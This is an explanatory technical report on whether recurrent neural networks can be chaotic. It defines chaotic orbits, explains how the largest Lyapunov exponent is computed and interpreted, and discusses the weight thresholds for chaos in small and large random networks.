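# Can recurrent neural networks exhibit chaos? The largest Lyapunov exponent as a test

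## What would it mean for a recurrent network to be chaotic?

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequential data, such as text, speech or temperature records. It processes one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The same rule updates the state at every step, so the network is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state and any outside input determine its next state.

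A chaotic dynamical system follows an exact rule with no randomness, yet a tiny difference between two starting points grows until the two histories look unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic systems as deterministic and nonlinear, with aperiodic behaviour and sensitive dependence on where they start. Recurrent networks are usually deterministic and nonlinear by construction. Whether a given network is also aperiodic and sensitive to where it starts depends on its weights and on how one runs it.

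### The network as a repeated map

All the common designs fit one formula, which Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, write as

z_t = F(z_{t-1}, s_t).

Here z_t is the state at step t, s_t is the input at that step, and F is the update rule, whose weights come from training. The state must include everything the network passes to the next step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) passes on two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, so z_t contains both. An LSTM with two units therefore has a four-dimensional state.

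This report discusses three families of recurrent network. A plain network multiplies its state by a fixed weight matrix, adds the weighted input and a constant (the bias), and passes each resulting number through a function such as tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A gated network, such as the LSTM or the gated recurrent unit (GRU), also computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. A unitary network multiplies a state of complex numbers by a unitary matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, and then applies an activation function.

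An orbit is the sequence of states a network passes through when F is applied repeatedly from some starting state. Most orbits eventually end up in an attractor, which Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, define as a set that no orbit leaves once inside and that draws in every orbit starting close enough. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, give a practical way to find one. They run the system until its statistics stop changing, and the states from then on trace out the attractor.

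A network can have several attractors, each reached from its own set of starting states, so chaos is strictly a property of an orbit or an attractor. "A chaotic network" is shorthand for a network with at least one chaotic attractor. The same network may settle into non-chaotic behavior from a different starting state.

### Four kinds of long-run behaviour

With the input held at zero, a bounded orbit can end in one of four main ways.

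| Long-run behaviour | Example | Two nearby starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point: the state stops changing | z_t = tanh(0.5 z_{t-1}), which shrinks towards 0 | Merge |
| Cycle: a finite list of states repeats | z_t = tanh(−2 z_{t-1}), which ends up flipping between about 0.96 and −0.96 | Merge, and flip in step |
| Quasi-periodic motion: regular rhythms combine and never quite repeat | A point that moves one radian around a circle at every step | Keep their distance, or drift apart slowly |
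| Chaos: irregular motion that never repeats | x_t = 4x_{t-1}(1 − x_{t-1}), with x between 0 and 1 | Separate exponentially until the gap is about as wide as the attractor |

The first two examples are plain networks with a single unit. The last is the logistic map, a standard textbook case rather than a network, useful here because readers can follow it by hand.

Quasi-periodic motion is the easiest of the regular kinds to mistake for chaos. A full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number, so the point in the third example never lands on the same spot twice, and over time comes arbitrarily close to every spot on the circle. A plot of such an orbit can look as irregular as a chaotic one, but the two differ in how neighbouring states separate. Mikhaeil and colleagues describe neighbouring states in quasi-periodic motion as separating linearly with time, and prove that small differences on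 a quasi-periodic attractor grow or shrink more slowly than any exponential.

### The definition of a chaotic orbit

In this report, an orbit is chaotic if it stays bounded, does not settle into a fixed point, a cycle or quasi-periodic motion, and has nearby states that separate exponentially. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average exponential rate, per step, at which a very small gap between states grows, so the last condition means that λ is above zero. This definition is close to that of Mikhaeil and colleagues, who require that an orbit not approach a cycle and have at least one positive exponent. They add that a positive exponent is a standard signature of chaos when the motion is bounded.

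Each part rules out something that the other two let through.

The first condition for chaos is that orbits stay bounded. The rule x_t = 2x_{t-1} doubles the gap between any two orbits at every step, so λ is positive (ln 2, about 0.69). But every orbit except the one at zero goes to infinity, so the rule is not chaotic. A plain tanh network always meets the condition because its values stay between −1 and 1. A network built on the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through unchanged, has no such limit, so one has to check that its orbits stay bounded.

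The second part of the definition excludes orbits that sit on an unstable fixed point, cycle or quasi-periodic orbit. In the one-unit network z_t = tanh(2 z_{t-1}), a state of exactly 0 stays at 0 forever, but a state of 0.001 moves to about 0.002, then 0.004, and eventually settles near 0.96. The orbit at 0 therefore has a positive exponent, again ln 2, even though the state never changes. *Defining Chaos* (Hunt and Ott, 2015) makes the same point about repelling fixed points in general. Unstable cycles and quasi-periodic orbits raise the same problem. *Toward a Theory of Chaos* uses a broader exclusion, ruling out any orbit that approaches a limit set on which the dynamics is simple.

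The third part depends on how fast orbits separate, not only on whether they do. Hunt and Ott discuss a map with two angles, φ and θ. Each step adds θ to φ and adds a fixed irrational fraction of a turn to θ. Two orbits that start with slightly different values of θ keep that difference, which adds to the gap in φ at every step. The orbits therefore separate, and each comes close to every point of the space, but the gap grows only linearly and both Lyapunov exponents are zero. A gap of one ten-millionth takes about ten million steps to reach 1 if it grows by its original size at each step, but only 24 if it doubles each time.

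### Stretching and folding

The first and third parts of the definition seem to conflict. If neighbours separate exponentially, how can the orbit stay inside a bounded region?

The logistic map shows how. It stretches the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole interval, then lays the upper half over the same range in reverse, like a strip of dough pulled to twice its length and folded back on itself. Stretching separates neighbouring points, while folding keeps them within the interval and brings together points that were far apart.

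The classic two-dimensional example is the horseshoe map, which Hunt and Ott also work through. The map squeezes a square from the sides, stretches it upwards to more than twice its height, and bends the tall strip over so that two lengths of it cross the original square. A second application gives four lengths, and a third gives eight. In a plain network, the weight matrix can stretch the set of states, while tanh, which flattens out as its output nears −1 or 1, bends the result and keeps it in a box.

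Folding also prevents the gap between two distinct states from growing exponentially forever. The gap stops growing once it is comparable in size to the attractor, so its final size reflects the size of the attractor. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, warn that a weakly chaotic system with a large attractor can therefore show a wider final gap than a strongly chaotic system with a small one. The largest Lyapunov exponent avoids this problem because it measures the growth rate of gaps too small for folding to affect.

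### Other definitions

Not everyone uses the working definition of chaos, and researchers have not agreed on one. Hunt and Ott say so, as does *Rigorously proven chaos in chemical kinetics* (2024), which lists several candidate definitions and attributes the one based on a positive Lyapunov exponent to physicists.

The best-known mathematical alternative is Robert Devaney's definition, which requires sensitive dependence, periodic orbits arbitrarily close to every point, and a single orbit that comes arbitrarily close to every point. It doesn't specify how fast nearby orbits must separate. The requirement for periodic orbits is also awkward for networks with input. A system under quasi-periodic forcing has no periodic orbits when the forcing is counted as part of the state, so it can never be chaotic in Devaney's sense, however wildly it behaves. Clark Robinson's version drops this requirement,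 but then the map with two angles counts as chaotic. Hunt and Ott prefer expansion entropy, which measures, roughly, how fast volumes grow inside a chosen region after allowing for the orbits that escape from it.

For attractors, these disagreements matter less than they may seem to. Hunt and Ott accept a positive exponent as a good definition of a chaotic attractor, apart from some contrived cases, and Magri and colleagues treat the exceptions as pathological for engineering purposes. Jalan and colleagues give a Devaney-style definition for maps on an interval but use the sign of a Lyapunov exponent for LSTMs. That seems reasonable, because verifying dense periodic orbits in a network with hundreds of units is impractical.

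### Three ways of running the same network

A more serious source of confusion is that "the network" can mean three different dynamical systems, all with the same trained weights.

In a **zero-input run**, the external input is zero at every step, so the next state depends only on the current state and the biases. Laurent and von Brecht study this case because input can produce "essentially any possible response", which would hide what the design does by itself. They add that it approximates moments in real use when an input barely affects the state. Jalan and colleagues describe a variant for trained LSTMs in which one feeds in real data until the state reaches its usual operating region, nudges a copy of the hidden state slightly, then switches the input off and checks whether the nudged and original copies separate.

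In a **driven run**, the input comes from an outside sequence, such as the words of a text. The update rule is effectively different at each step, and an irregular orbit doesn't show that the network is chaotic, because irregular input will produce one even in a stable network. The right comparison is between two copies of the network with the same weights and input sequence but slightly different starting states. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) makes this comparison, driving both copies with the same noise, and Hunt and Ott also judge chaos by the response to one particular input.

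Mikhaeil and colleagues note that any driven system can be turned into an undriven one by adding time to its state, which lets their theorems cover both cases. But the added time variable grows forever, so "bounded" and "settles into a cycle" have to refer to the network's own variables. Those may never settle if the input keeps changing, so a driven run counts as regular if the two copies merge.

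In a **closed-loop run**, the network's output becomes its next input, as when a forecasting model predicts tomorrow's value and then uses that prediction to forecast the day after. The effect is simplest to calculate in a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random internal weights in which training adjusts only the output weights. With zero input, and leaving biases aside, the matrix that acts on the state at each step is the internal matrix A. With the loop closed, as Jalan and colleagues show, it is A + W_in W_out, where W_in is the input matrix and W_out is the output matrix. A test for chaos therefore need not give the same result in both cases, and the usual design aims for different results. Magri and colleagues set up the reservoir so that the effect of its starting state fades while data drive it, and then close the loop to imitate a chaotic system.

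The first two kinds of run can also give opposite answers about whether a network is chaotic, as Laurent and von Brecht showed in 2016. They trained an LSTM with 228 units on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With zero input, two orbits that started within about one ten-millionth of each other in every component stayed close for a while and then diverged strongly. With real text as input, two orbits that started far apart came together after about 70 steps.

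*Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions* (2025) reports that LSTMs cross between order and chaos many times during training, so whether a network is chaotic with zero input can also depend on when training stopped.

### Why people ask

The size of λ matters partly because it limits how far ahead the network can be predicted. The inverse of λ is the Lyapunov time, the average time a small gap between two states takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If λ is 0.1 per step, the Lyapunov time is 10 steps, and knowing the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 69 steps.

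Chaos also matters for training. The usual method adjusts the weights by calculating how a change at an early step affects the error at a later one, and this calculation multiplies together the same derivatives that determine λ. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that the resulting training signals grow without limit when the network has a chaotic attractor, and stay bounded when it converges to a stable fixed point or cycle. The 2025 LSTM experiments also suggest that the locally best moments to stop training fall at the transitions between order and chaos.

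Scientists who model weather or brain activity may instead want a network to reproduce chaos. A network that can only settle into a fixed point or a cycle may forecast a chaotic system well for a few steps, but when run in closed loop it will eventually become regular in a way that the real system does not.

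## What does the largest Lyapunov exponent measure, and how is it computed?

When the gap between two states is too small for folding to matter, the update rule acts on it almost exactly like a matrix. We can therefore compute λ by multiplying the matrices from successive steps and measuring how fast their product grows.

### From one step to many

Take an orbit z_1, z_2, … and a second orbit that starts a tiny vector u_1 away and receives the same inputs. After one step the gap is

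u_2 = F(z_1 + u_1, s_2) − F(z_1, s_2) ≈ J_2 u_1.

J_t is the step Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one. For a plain tanh network with weight matrix W, J_t = D_t W, where D_t is a diagonal matrix with an entry 1 − z² for each component z of the new state. A unit whose output is close to −1 or 1 has an entry near zero, so a small change in its input barely changes its output. D_t varies along the orbit, while W stays fixed.

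By the chain rule, the gap after many steps is u_T ≈ J_T J_{T−1} ··· J_2 u_1. The spectral norm of this product, written ‖·‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any starting gap. If that factor grows roughly like e^{λT}, its logarithm divided by T approaches λ, which gives the definition that Mikhaeil and colleagues use:

λ = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) ln ‖J_T J_{T−1} ··· J_2‖.

The choice of matrix norm doesn't affect the exponent, because it changes the size of the product by at most a constant factor, and the logarithm of that factor, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, stress that one must take the starting gap to zero before taking T to infinity. In the opposite order, a bounded chaotic attractor gives an exponent of zero, because a gap of any fixed size eventually stops growing.

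The logistic map from the previous section illustrates this averaging. Its state is a single number, so J_t is 4 − 8x_{t−1}. Starting from x = 0.3, the first four factors have sizes 1.6, 2.72, 0.30 and 3.95. The third step shrinks the gap to less than a third because the orbit passes close to the fold at 0.5. The product of the four factors is about 5.18, so their logarithms average 0.41 per step. Over a long orbit, the average converges to ln 2, about 0.69, for almost every starting point.

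### Why single Jacobians mislead

With more than one dimension, the size of each matrix is no longer enough. Consider these two:

```
A = | 0.5   2.0 |      B = | 0.5   0.0 |
    | 0.0   0.5 |          | 2.0   0.5 |
```

Each has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) of 0.5. If every step Jacobian were A, all gaps would shrink to zero and λ would be ln 0.5, about −0.69. The same holds for B. But if they alternate, two steps together multiply the gap by

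```
AB = | 4.25   1.00 |
     | 1.00   0.25 |
```

whose largest eigenvalue is about 4.49. The gap therefore grows by that factor every two steps, and λ is half of ln 4.49, about 0.75.

A stretches a vertical gap and turns it mostly horizontal, while B stretches a horizontal gap and turns it mostly vertical. Each matrix therefore leaves the gap pointing in roughly the direction that the other stretches. The eigenvalues don't reflect this stretching because they describe only the directions that a matrix maps onto themselves.

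The error can also go the other way, with spectral radii above 1 but a negative λ. Suppose two matrices alternate, one multiplying the first component by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the other doing the reverse. Both have a spectral radius of 3, but every two steps multiply any gap by 0.3, so λ is (ln 0.3)/2, or about −0.60.

Averaging the largest eigenvalues of the step Jacobians is not a valid test. Mikhaeil and colleagues loosely describe the condition for growth that way, but their formula correctly uses the norm of the whole product of Jacobians. At a fixed point the distinction doesn't matter, because the Jacobian is the same at every step and λ is the logarithm of its spectral radius.

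Spectral norms give an upper bound on λ. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so if every step Jacobian has a norm of at most 0.9, λ is at most ln 0.9, which is negative, and the orbit is not chaotic. Norms above 1 don't prove that λ is positive.

### Oseledets' theorem and its starting states

The main guarantee that this limit exists is the multiplicative ergodic theorem, which Valery Oseledets proved in 1968. The theorem starts from an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that the update rule leaves unchanged, so a state drawn from it still has the same distribution after an update. *Notes on the Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem* (2017) defines the measure as ergodic if every set of states that the dynamics preserves has probability 0 or 1.

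The theorem also needs the matrices not to stretch or squash too violently on average. In the version that *Spectral asymptotics for the vectorial damped wave equation* (2021) states, the logarithms of the norms of the Jacobian products and of their inverses must have finite averages. Then, for almost every state under the measure:

- The growth rates exist and form a finite list, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_N, with one rate for each dimension of the state. This list is the Lyapunov spectrum.
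- The largest rate, λ_1, equals the limit in the formula for λ.
- If the measure is ergodic, the list is the same for almost every state.

A network of rectified linear units can have Jacobians with no inverse, because the derivative of an inactive unit is zero. Other versions of the theorem cover this case and allow some exponents to be minus infinity.

"Almost every" here means all states except a set with probability zero under the invariant measure. In the logistic map, the state 0 stays at 0 and small gaps from it grow by a factor of 4 at each step, so its exponent is ln 4, twice the usual value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the point 0 has probability zero under the distribution that describes typical orbits.

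The restriction matters more for a network. A chaotic attractor usually has zero volume, so a randomly chosen starting state almost certainly lies off it, somewhere in its basin (the set of states whose orbits approach the attractor). Oseledets' theorem doesn't cover such states. To extend the result to them, we have to assume that orbits from almost every point of the basin, by volume, visit the attractor's states with the frequencies given by the invariant measure. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly and notes that numerical studies also make it.

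In some systems, the exponent does not exist for a set of starting states with positive volume. *Abundance of observable Lyapunov irregular sets* (2021) describes the first known example, a flow on a surface whose attractor is shaped like a figure 8, and constructs many more. In the maps of *Non-existence of Lyapunov exponents in the Newhouse domain* (2026), the running average of the growth rate moves back and forth forever between two separate ranges for every starting point in an open region.

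These are specially constructed systems rather than trained networks, and noise seems to remove the problem. *Lyapunov exponents for random maps* (Nakamura, Nakano and Toyokawa, 2021) proves that under any random disturbance it classes as physical noise, the set of starting points without an exponent has zero volume. The assumption that the exponent exists is therefore reasonable for networks, but unproven.

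Rectified linear units have no derivative at exactly zero, so an orbit that lands there has no well-defined Jacobian at that step. For a two-dimensional piecewise-linear map, *Constructing robust chaos* (2019) shows that the set of starting points whose orbits ever reach a switching line, where the map changes from one linear piece to another, has zero area. But that doesn't prove that the set has zero probability under the attractor's invariant measure. In practice, software assigns a derivative of 0 or 1 at the switching point.

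### Reading the sign

A recurrent network updates in discrete steps, while much of the literature on Lyapunov exponents concerns systems that change continuously. The sign of the largest exponent has a slightly different meaning in the two cases.

| λ | Network updated step by step | System in continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Stable fixed point or stable cycle | Stable fixed point |
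| Zero | Quasi-periodic motion, or a fixed point or cycle on the edge of losing stability | Stable cycle or quasi-periodic motion |
| Above zero | Chaos, if the orbit also meets the other conditions in the definition | The same |

Cycles have different largest exponents in continuous and discrete time. In continuous time, a state pushed slightly forward along its cycle stays ahead by about the same amount forever, which gives an exponent of zero. A discrete cycle has only finitely many states, so a state can't be pushed slightly along it. This is why Özalp, Margazoglou and Magri (2023) read zero as a sign of a periodic orbit, while Mikhaeil and colleagues associate cycles with negative exponents. A network that imitates a smooth oscillation in closed loop can still have an exponent close to zero, because its states may fill out a closed curve instead of repeating exactly.

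When the network receives input, the Jacobians depend on that input as well as on the state, but the formula is the same. A negative λ then means that copies of the network started in nearby states converge. The sign of λ can be misleading in some cases, which a later section covers.

λ is easiest to interpret as a doubling time, ln 2 / λ. If λ is 0.05 per step, a small gap doubles about every 14 steps, and a gap of one millionth grows to about 1 after about 276 steps.

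Exponents can be compared directly only when they are in the same units. Clark and Engelken and colleagues report rates per unit of time, while this report uses rates per step. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection and a standard test case for chaos, has a largest exponent of about 0.905 per unit of time. A network that reproduced it perfectly with steps of 0.01 time units would have a λ of about 0.009 per step and a doubling time of about 77 steps.

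### Computing the exponent from Jacobians

Multiplying the Jacobians directly soon fails. If the product doubles at each step, then after about 1,024 steps it exceeds the largest number that double precision can hold. If it shrinks, it eventually rounds to zero.

When only the largest exponent matters, one can track a single perturbation vector and reset its length to 1 after each step. The vector's length just before each reset is the growth factor for that step, and λ is the average of the logarithms of these factors. In the alternating example above, starting from a vertical unit vector and applying A first, the factors are 2.06, 2.12, 2.12 and so on, and their average logarithm approaches 0.75. A random starting vector works because it almost certainly has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component soon dominates.

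Finding several exponents requires several vectors, and resetting their lengths isn't enough because they all turn towards the direction of fastest growth until they are numerically indistinguishable. Magri and colleagues give the three Lorenz exponents as 0.905, about 0 and −14.57, so the ratio between the strongest and weakest stretching passes 10^16, roughly the limit of double precision, in under 2.4 time units.

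The standard remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular again at regular intervals, using a QR factorisation. This writes a matrix as the product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and R, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero. The full procedure is:

1. Run the network until its state reaches the attractor, and discard this warm-up.
2. Choose as many random perpendicular unit vectors as the exponents wanted, and make them the columns of Q.
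3. At each step, compute the new state and its Jacobian J_t, and replace Q by J_t Q.
4. Every few steps, factorise the result as QR, keep the new Q, and add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to its own running total.
5. Discard the first stretch of these totals as well, since the vectors need time to line up with the right directions.
6. Divide each total by the number of steps it covers. The first is λ, and the rest estimate the other exponents in order.

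The diagonal of R gives the Lyapunov exponents because products of its entries are volumes. The first entry is the length of the first vector, and the product of the first two is the area of the parallelogram that the first two vectors span. Lengths grow at the rate λ_1 and areas at λ_1 + λ_2, so the second entry grows at the rate λ_2. Higher-dimensional volumes give the remaining exponents in the same way.

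The Jacobian must match the system under test. For an LSTM, it must include both the hidden state and the cell state. When the network runs in closed loop, it must also include the path from the state through the output and back into the input, as in the LSTM calculations of Özalp and colleagues.

The best interval between factorisations depends on how far apart the exponents are. Engelken and colleagues recommend an interval proportional to the logarithm of the acceptable ratio between the longest and shortest stretching, divided by λ_1 − λ_m, where λ_m is the smallest exponent needed. Waiting too long makes the smallest exponents inaccurate first, so the lower end of the spectrum looks flat. The largest exponent is affected much less, so someone who needs only λ can factorise less often and avoid most of the computation.

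The other main choice is how long to run the computation. In simulations of random networks, Clark discards at least 300 units of time, allows another 200 for the vectors to line up, and then averages over 2,000 to 8,000 units, factorising every half unit. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2022) uses far less computation for trained LSTMs, averaging over ten input sequences of 100 steps each, which takes about 4% of the training time.

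The basic version of the method that needs less computation starts every sequence from a zero state and includes the transient in the average. If the transient changes the size of the perturbation by a factor of 10, it shifts a 100-step estimate by 0.023 per step. Averaging over more sequences doesn't remove the shift if it is similar in each one. This error hardly matters when comparing networks whose exponents differ by several tenths, but it can give an exponent near zero the wrong sign.

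Engelken and colleagues ran eight convergence checks, several of which apply to any network. Lengthening the run, shortening the interval between factorisations, starting from a different random Q, or raising the numerical precision should not change the result noticeably. It is also worth starting from different network states, though a different result may then be real rather than a numerical error, since the network may have more than one attractor.

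The standard procedure must process the steps in order because each reset depends on the one before. *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation* (2025) avoids this with a number format that covers a much wider range, which lets a graphics processor handle many steps at once. The speed advantage over the sequential method grows quickly only up to around 100,000 steps, when the processor has no spare capacity left.

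### Following two orbits instead

One can also estimate λ without derivatives, by running the network twice from slightly different states. Magri and colleagues recommend starting on the attractor with a random gap of 10^−9 to 10^−3, plotting the logarithm of the gap over time, and measuring the slope of the straight part. They suggest averaging several runs because individual runs are noisy. The average of ten runs on the Lorenz system was 0.929, within 3% of the 0.905 from the QR method.

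The most common mistake is to measure for too long, which in practice amounts to taking the limits in the wrong order. Suppose λ is 0.05, the starting gap is one millionth, and the attractor is about 1 unit wide. The gap stops growing after about 276 steps, when it is as wide as the attractor. Dividing its total logarithmic growth by 1,000 steps gives an estimate for λ of about 0.014, and dividing by 10,000 gives about 0.001.

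If the gap is too small, rounding can erase it. Neural networks often run in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. Adding 10^−9 to a state component of 0.7 therefore changes nothing, and the two orbits stay identical however chaotic the network is. Gaps at the lower end of the recommended range need double precision.

To prevent saturation, every few steps one moves the second orbit back to its original distance from the first, keeping the direction of the gap, and adds the logarithm of the gap's growth since the last reset to a running total. The resets must be frequent enough to keep the gap small. In simulations of fluids driven by their own particles, *Measures of Chaotic Advection in Simulations of Active Nematics* (2026) found consistent exponents for several short intervals between resets but lost accuracy with a longer one.

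*Numerical integration of variational equations* (2010) describes the two-orbit method as less efficient and less reliable than evolving the perturbation with exact derivatives, whenever those derivatives are available. For neural networks they nearly always are, because training software computes them automatically. The two-orbit method is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on a correct Jacobian. Engelken and colleagues used it to confirm their largest exponents.

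Both methods can go wrong on short runs, because a stable system may amplify a gap before shrinking it. The matrix A above, applied repeatedly, doubles a vertical gap at the first step, and the gap doesn't fall below its original size until the fifth step. An estimate after three steps would be about 0.14, but the true exponent is −0.69.

### What the rest of the spectrum adds

The largest exponent describes only the fastest-growing direction. The full spectrum also gives an estimate of the attractor's dimension, through a formula that James Kaplan and James Yorke proposed:

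D = k + (λ_1 + … + λ_k) / |λ_{k+1}|.

Here k is the number of exponents that can be added, starting with the largest, before the sum becomes negative. In the Lorenz system, small lengths and areas grow, but small volumes shrink quickly, so k is 2. D is then 2 + 0.905/14.57, or about 2.06, slightly more than the dimension of a surface.

Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that D equals the information dimension, which describes how the attractor's states fill space at finer and finer scales. Mathematicians have proved this only in special cases. The formula uses only the exponents down to the point where the running sum turns negative, so it is practical to compute for large networks. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) needed only the top 10% of the exponents for networks of 2,000 units.

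The sum of the positive exponents estimates the entropy rate, the rate at which observing the motion reveals details of the starting state that were at first too small to see. David Ruelle proved that the entropy rate never exceeds this sum, and Yakov Pesin showed that the two are equal under suitable conditions on the invariant measure. For the Lorenz system, the sum is 0.905 nats, or about 1.3 bits, per unit of time.

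The attractor's dimension and entropy rate can fall even as λ rises. Engelken and colleagues studied random tanh networks of 1,000 units, updated in discrete steps. As they strengthened the connections, the largest exponent kept rising, but the number of positive exponents eventually fell, so both the dimension and the entropy rate peaked and then declined. Past the peak, a small gap between trajectories grew faster on average, but in fewer directions.

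## Can a plain recurrent network be chaotic, and at what weights?

A plain recurrent network with only two units can be chaotic, and one can find its largest Lyapunov exponent by hand. Weights below a simple bound are too small for chaos, but above it, whether the network is chaotic depends on how the weights are arranged. The most precise results are for large networks with random weights.

### A chaotic network with two units

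Take two rectified linear units (ReLUs) with zero input. Their state h = (h_1, h_2) follows the rule h' = ReLU(Wh + b), where the prime marks the next step and

```
W = | 2  −4 |      b = |   0  |
    | 2  −4 |          | −1/2 |
```

This example is a calculation made here, not a published result. The two rows of W are identical, so both units receive the same number, x = 2h_1 − 4h_2, and the second unit then subtracts 1/2 from it. After one step h_1 is ReLU(x) and h_2 is ReLU(x − 1/2), so the new value of x is

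x' = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x between 0 and 1/2, the second unit is off and x' = 2x. For x between 1/2 and 1, both units are on and x' = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. This rule, called the tent map, stretches and folds the interval as the logistic map does, but its graph has straight sides.

A small change in the state changes x, and each later step multiplies the change in x by +2 or −2. After T steps its size has grown by a factor of 2^T, so λ = ln 2, about 0.69.

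The orbit also has to meet the other conditions for chaos. It is bounded, because x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. If x starts at an irrational number such as 1/√2, which gives about 0.707, 0.586, 0.828, 0.343, 0.686 and 0.627, the orbit never repeats, because any repeating value would solve a linear equation with integer coefficients and so be rational. The orbit can't converge to a cycle either, because the rule doubles every small gap. Quasi-periodic motion would need an exponent of zero, but every orbit that misses the kinks of the two units has an exponent of ln 2. An irrational x never reaches those kinks, which lie at 0 and 1/2. Mikhaeil and colleagues likewise assume, for ReLU networks in general, that a chaotic attractor never touches a border between linear pieces.

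Other starting states of this network behave differently. From x = 0.3, the orbit goes to 0.6, then 0.8, and then alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.8, which form an unstable cycle. If x starts below 0 or above 1, the network falls to zero within a few steps and stays there. In ordinary computer arithmetic, even the chaotic orbits end at zero, as a later section explains.

A single tanh unit with constant input is never chaotic, however large its weight. Its update, z' = tanh(wz + b), either always rises with z or always falls, so it can't produce the fold without a second unit. If w is positive and the second state is higher than the first, the third is higher than the second, and so on. The states keep rising but can't pass 1, so they converge to a fixed point. If the second state is lower than the first, the states fall to a fixed point in the same way. If w is negative, the same argument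 applies to every second state, so the orbit converges to a fixed point or a cycle of two states.

### How large the weights must be

For networks of any size, there is a bound on the weights below which chaos is impossible. Let γ be the steepest slope of the activation function. It is 1 for tanh and for ReLU, and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. In the step Jacobian J_t = D_t W, none of the slopes in D_t exceeds γ, so the norm of J_t is at most γ‖W‖. Multiplying these bounds over successive steps gives

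‖J_T J_{T−1} ··· J_2‖ ≤ (γ‖W‖)^{T−1}.

Taking logarithms, dividing by T and letting T grow gives λ ≤ ln(γ‖W‖). Chaos requires a positive λ, and therefore γ‖W‖ above 1. The spectral norm ‖W‖ must then exceed 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic sigmoid. Mikhaeil and colleagues state this condition as a corollary of their theorem on exploding gradients. They prove it by contradiction. If γ‖W‖ were at most 1, the product of Jacobians would stay bounded, but on a chaotic attractor it grows without limit.

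Input changes only the slopes in D_t, so the condition holds with or without input. It also holds for closed-loop runs if W includes the feedback path. The bound also limits how fast nearby trajectories can separate on average. With tanh and a norm of 1.1, λ is at most 0.095, so a small gap between trajectories takes at least seven steps on average to double.

A norm above the bound doesn't guarantee chaos. For example, a network of tanh units with no biases and W = 2I, where I is the identity matrix, has a norm of 2, but no unit affects any other. Each unit is a copy of the earlier one-unit network z' = tanh(2z), which settles near 0.96 or −0.96 unless it starts at zero. The slope of tanh there is only about 0.083, so each step multiplies a small gap by about 2 × 0.083 = 0.166, and λ is about −1.8. Replacing the 2 with 1,000 would make the network even more stable, because the units would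 saturate further.

Even in a chaotic network, the bound can be far above the true exponent. The two-unit ReLU network has a norm of √40, about 6.3, so the bound on λ is about 1.84, nearly three times the actual value. The norm measures the largest stretch when every unit is at its steepest slope. An orbit spends much of its time where slopes are lower, and the gap between two nearby orbits needn't point in the direction of greatest stretch.

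*High-dimensional random dynamical systems* (Fournier and Urbani, 2026) describes non-reciprocal coupling, where one unit's effect on another differs from the effect in return, as the main source of sustained motion in such systems. This kind of coupling is common in large random networks.

### The threshold in large random networks

In 1988 the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers introduced the model that most of this research still uses. It has N units that change continuously in time:

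dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(h_j).

The first term is a leak that pulls each unit back towards zero. Time is measured in units of the leak's time constant. J_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i. No unit connects to itself, and every other weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, where g is the coupling strength. In a network of 1,000 units with g = 1, a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.03.

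Simulating the equation in steps of size δ gives the update h' = (1 − δ)h + δJ tanh(h). When δ = 1, the leak term (1 − δ)h disappears, and the variable z = tanh(h) follows z' = tanh(Jz). This is the plain network with weight matrix J and no biases.

In the limit of large N, every orbit decays to zero when g is below 1, and the network is chaotic when g is above 1. The stability of the zero state explains part of this. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, so the eigenvalues of J determine whether small states grow. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix of this kind fill a disc of radius g around zero in the complex plane. Small states shrink in the leak-free network if all eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, and in the continuous one if all have real part below 1. Both conditions fail when the disc's radius passes 1. The spectral norm of such a matrix is close to 2g,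 by a standard result on random matrices, so the norm bound rules out chaos only below g = 1/2, although chaos doesn't start until g = 1.

Instability at zero doesn't by itself imply chaos, as W = 2I showed. The other half of the explanation is a mean-field theory, which replaces the rest of the network by its average effect on one unit. A unit's input is the sum of many small contributions with random signs, so in a large network it behaves like a Gaussian random signal. That signal has to have the same statistics as the activity that the units themselves produce. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, reviews the calculation. It centres on c(τ), the covariance between a unit's value at one time and its value a time τ later, which follows the equation of a ball rolling in a potential V:

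c''(τ) = −V'(c).

If c is constant, the network is at a fixed point, and if c is periodic, the network is in a cycle. If c decays to zero, the network is chaotic, because its units lose all correlation with their past even though nothing random acts on them. Above g = 1, only the decaying solution is stable.

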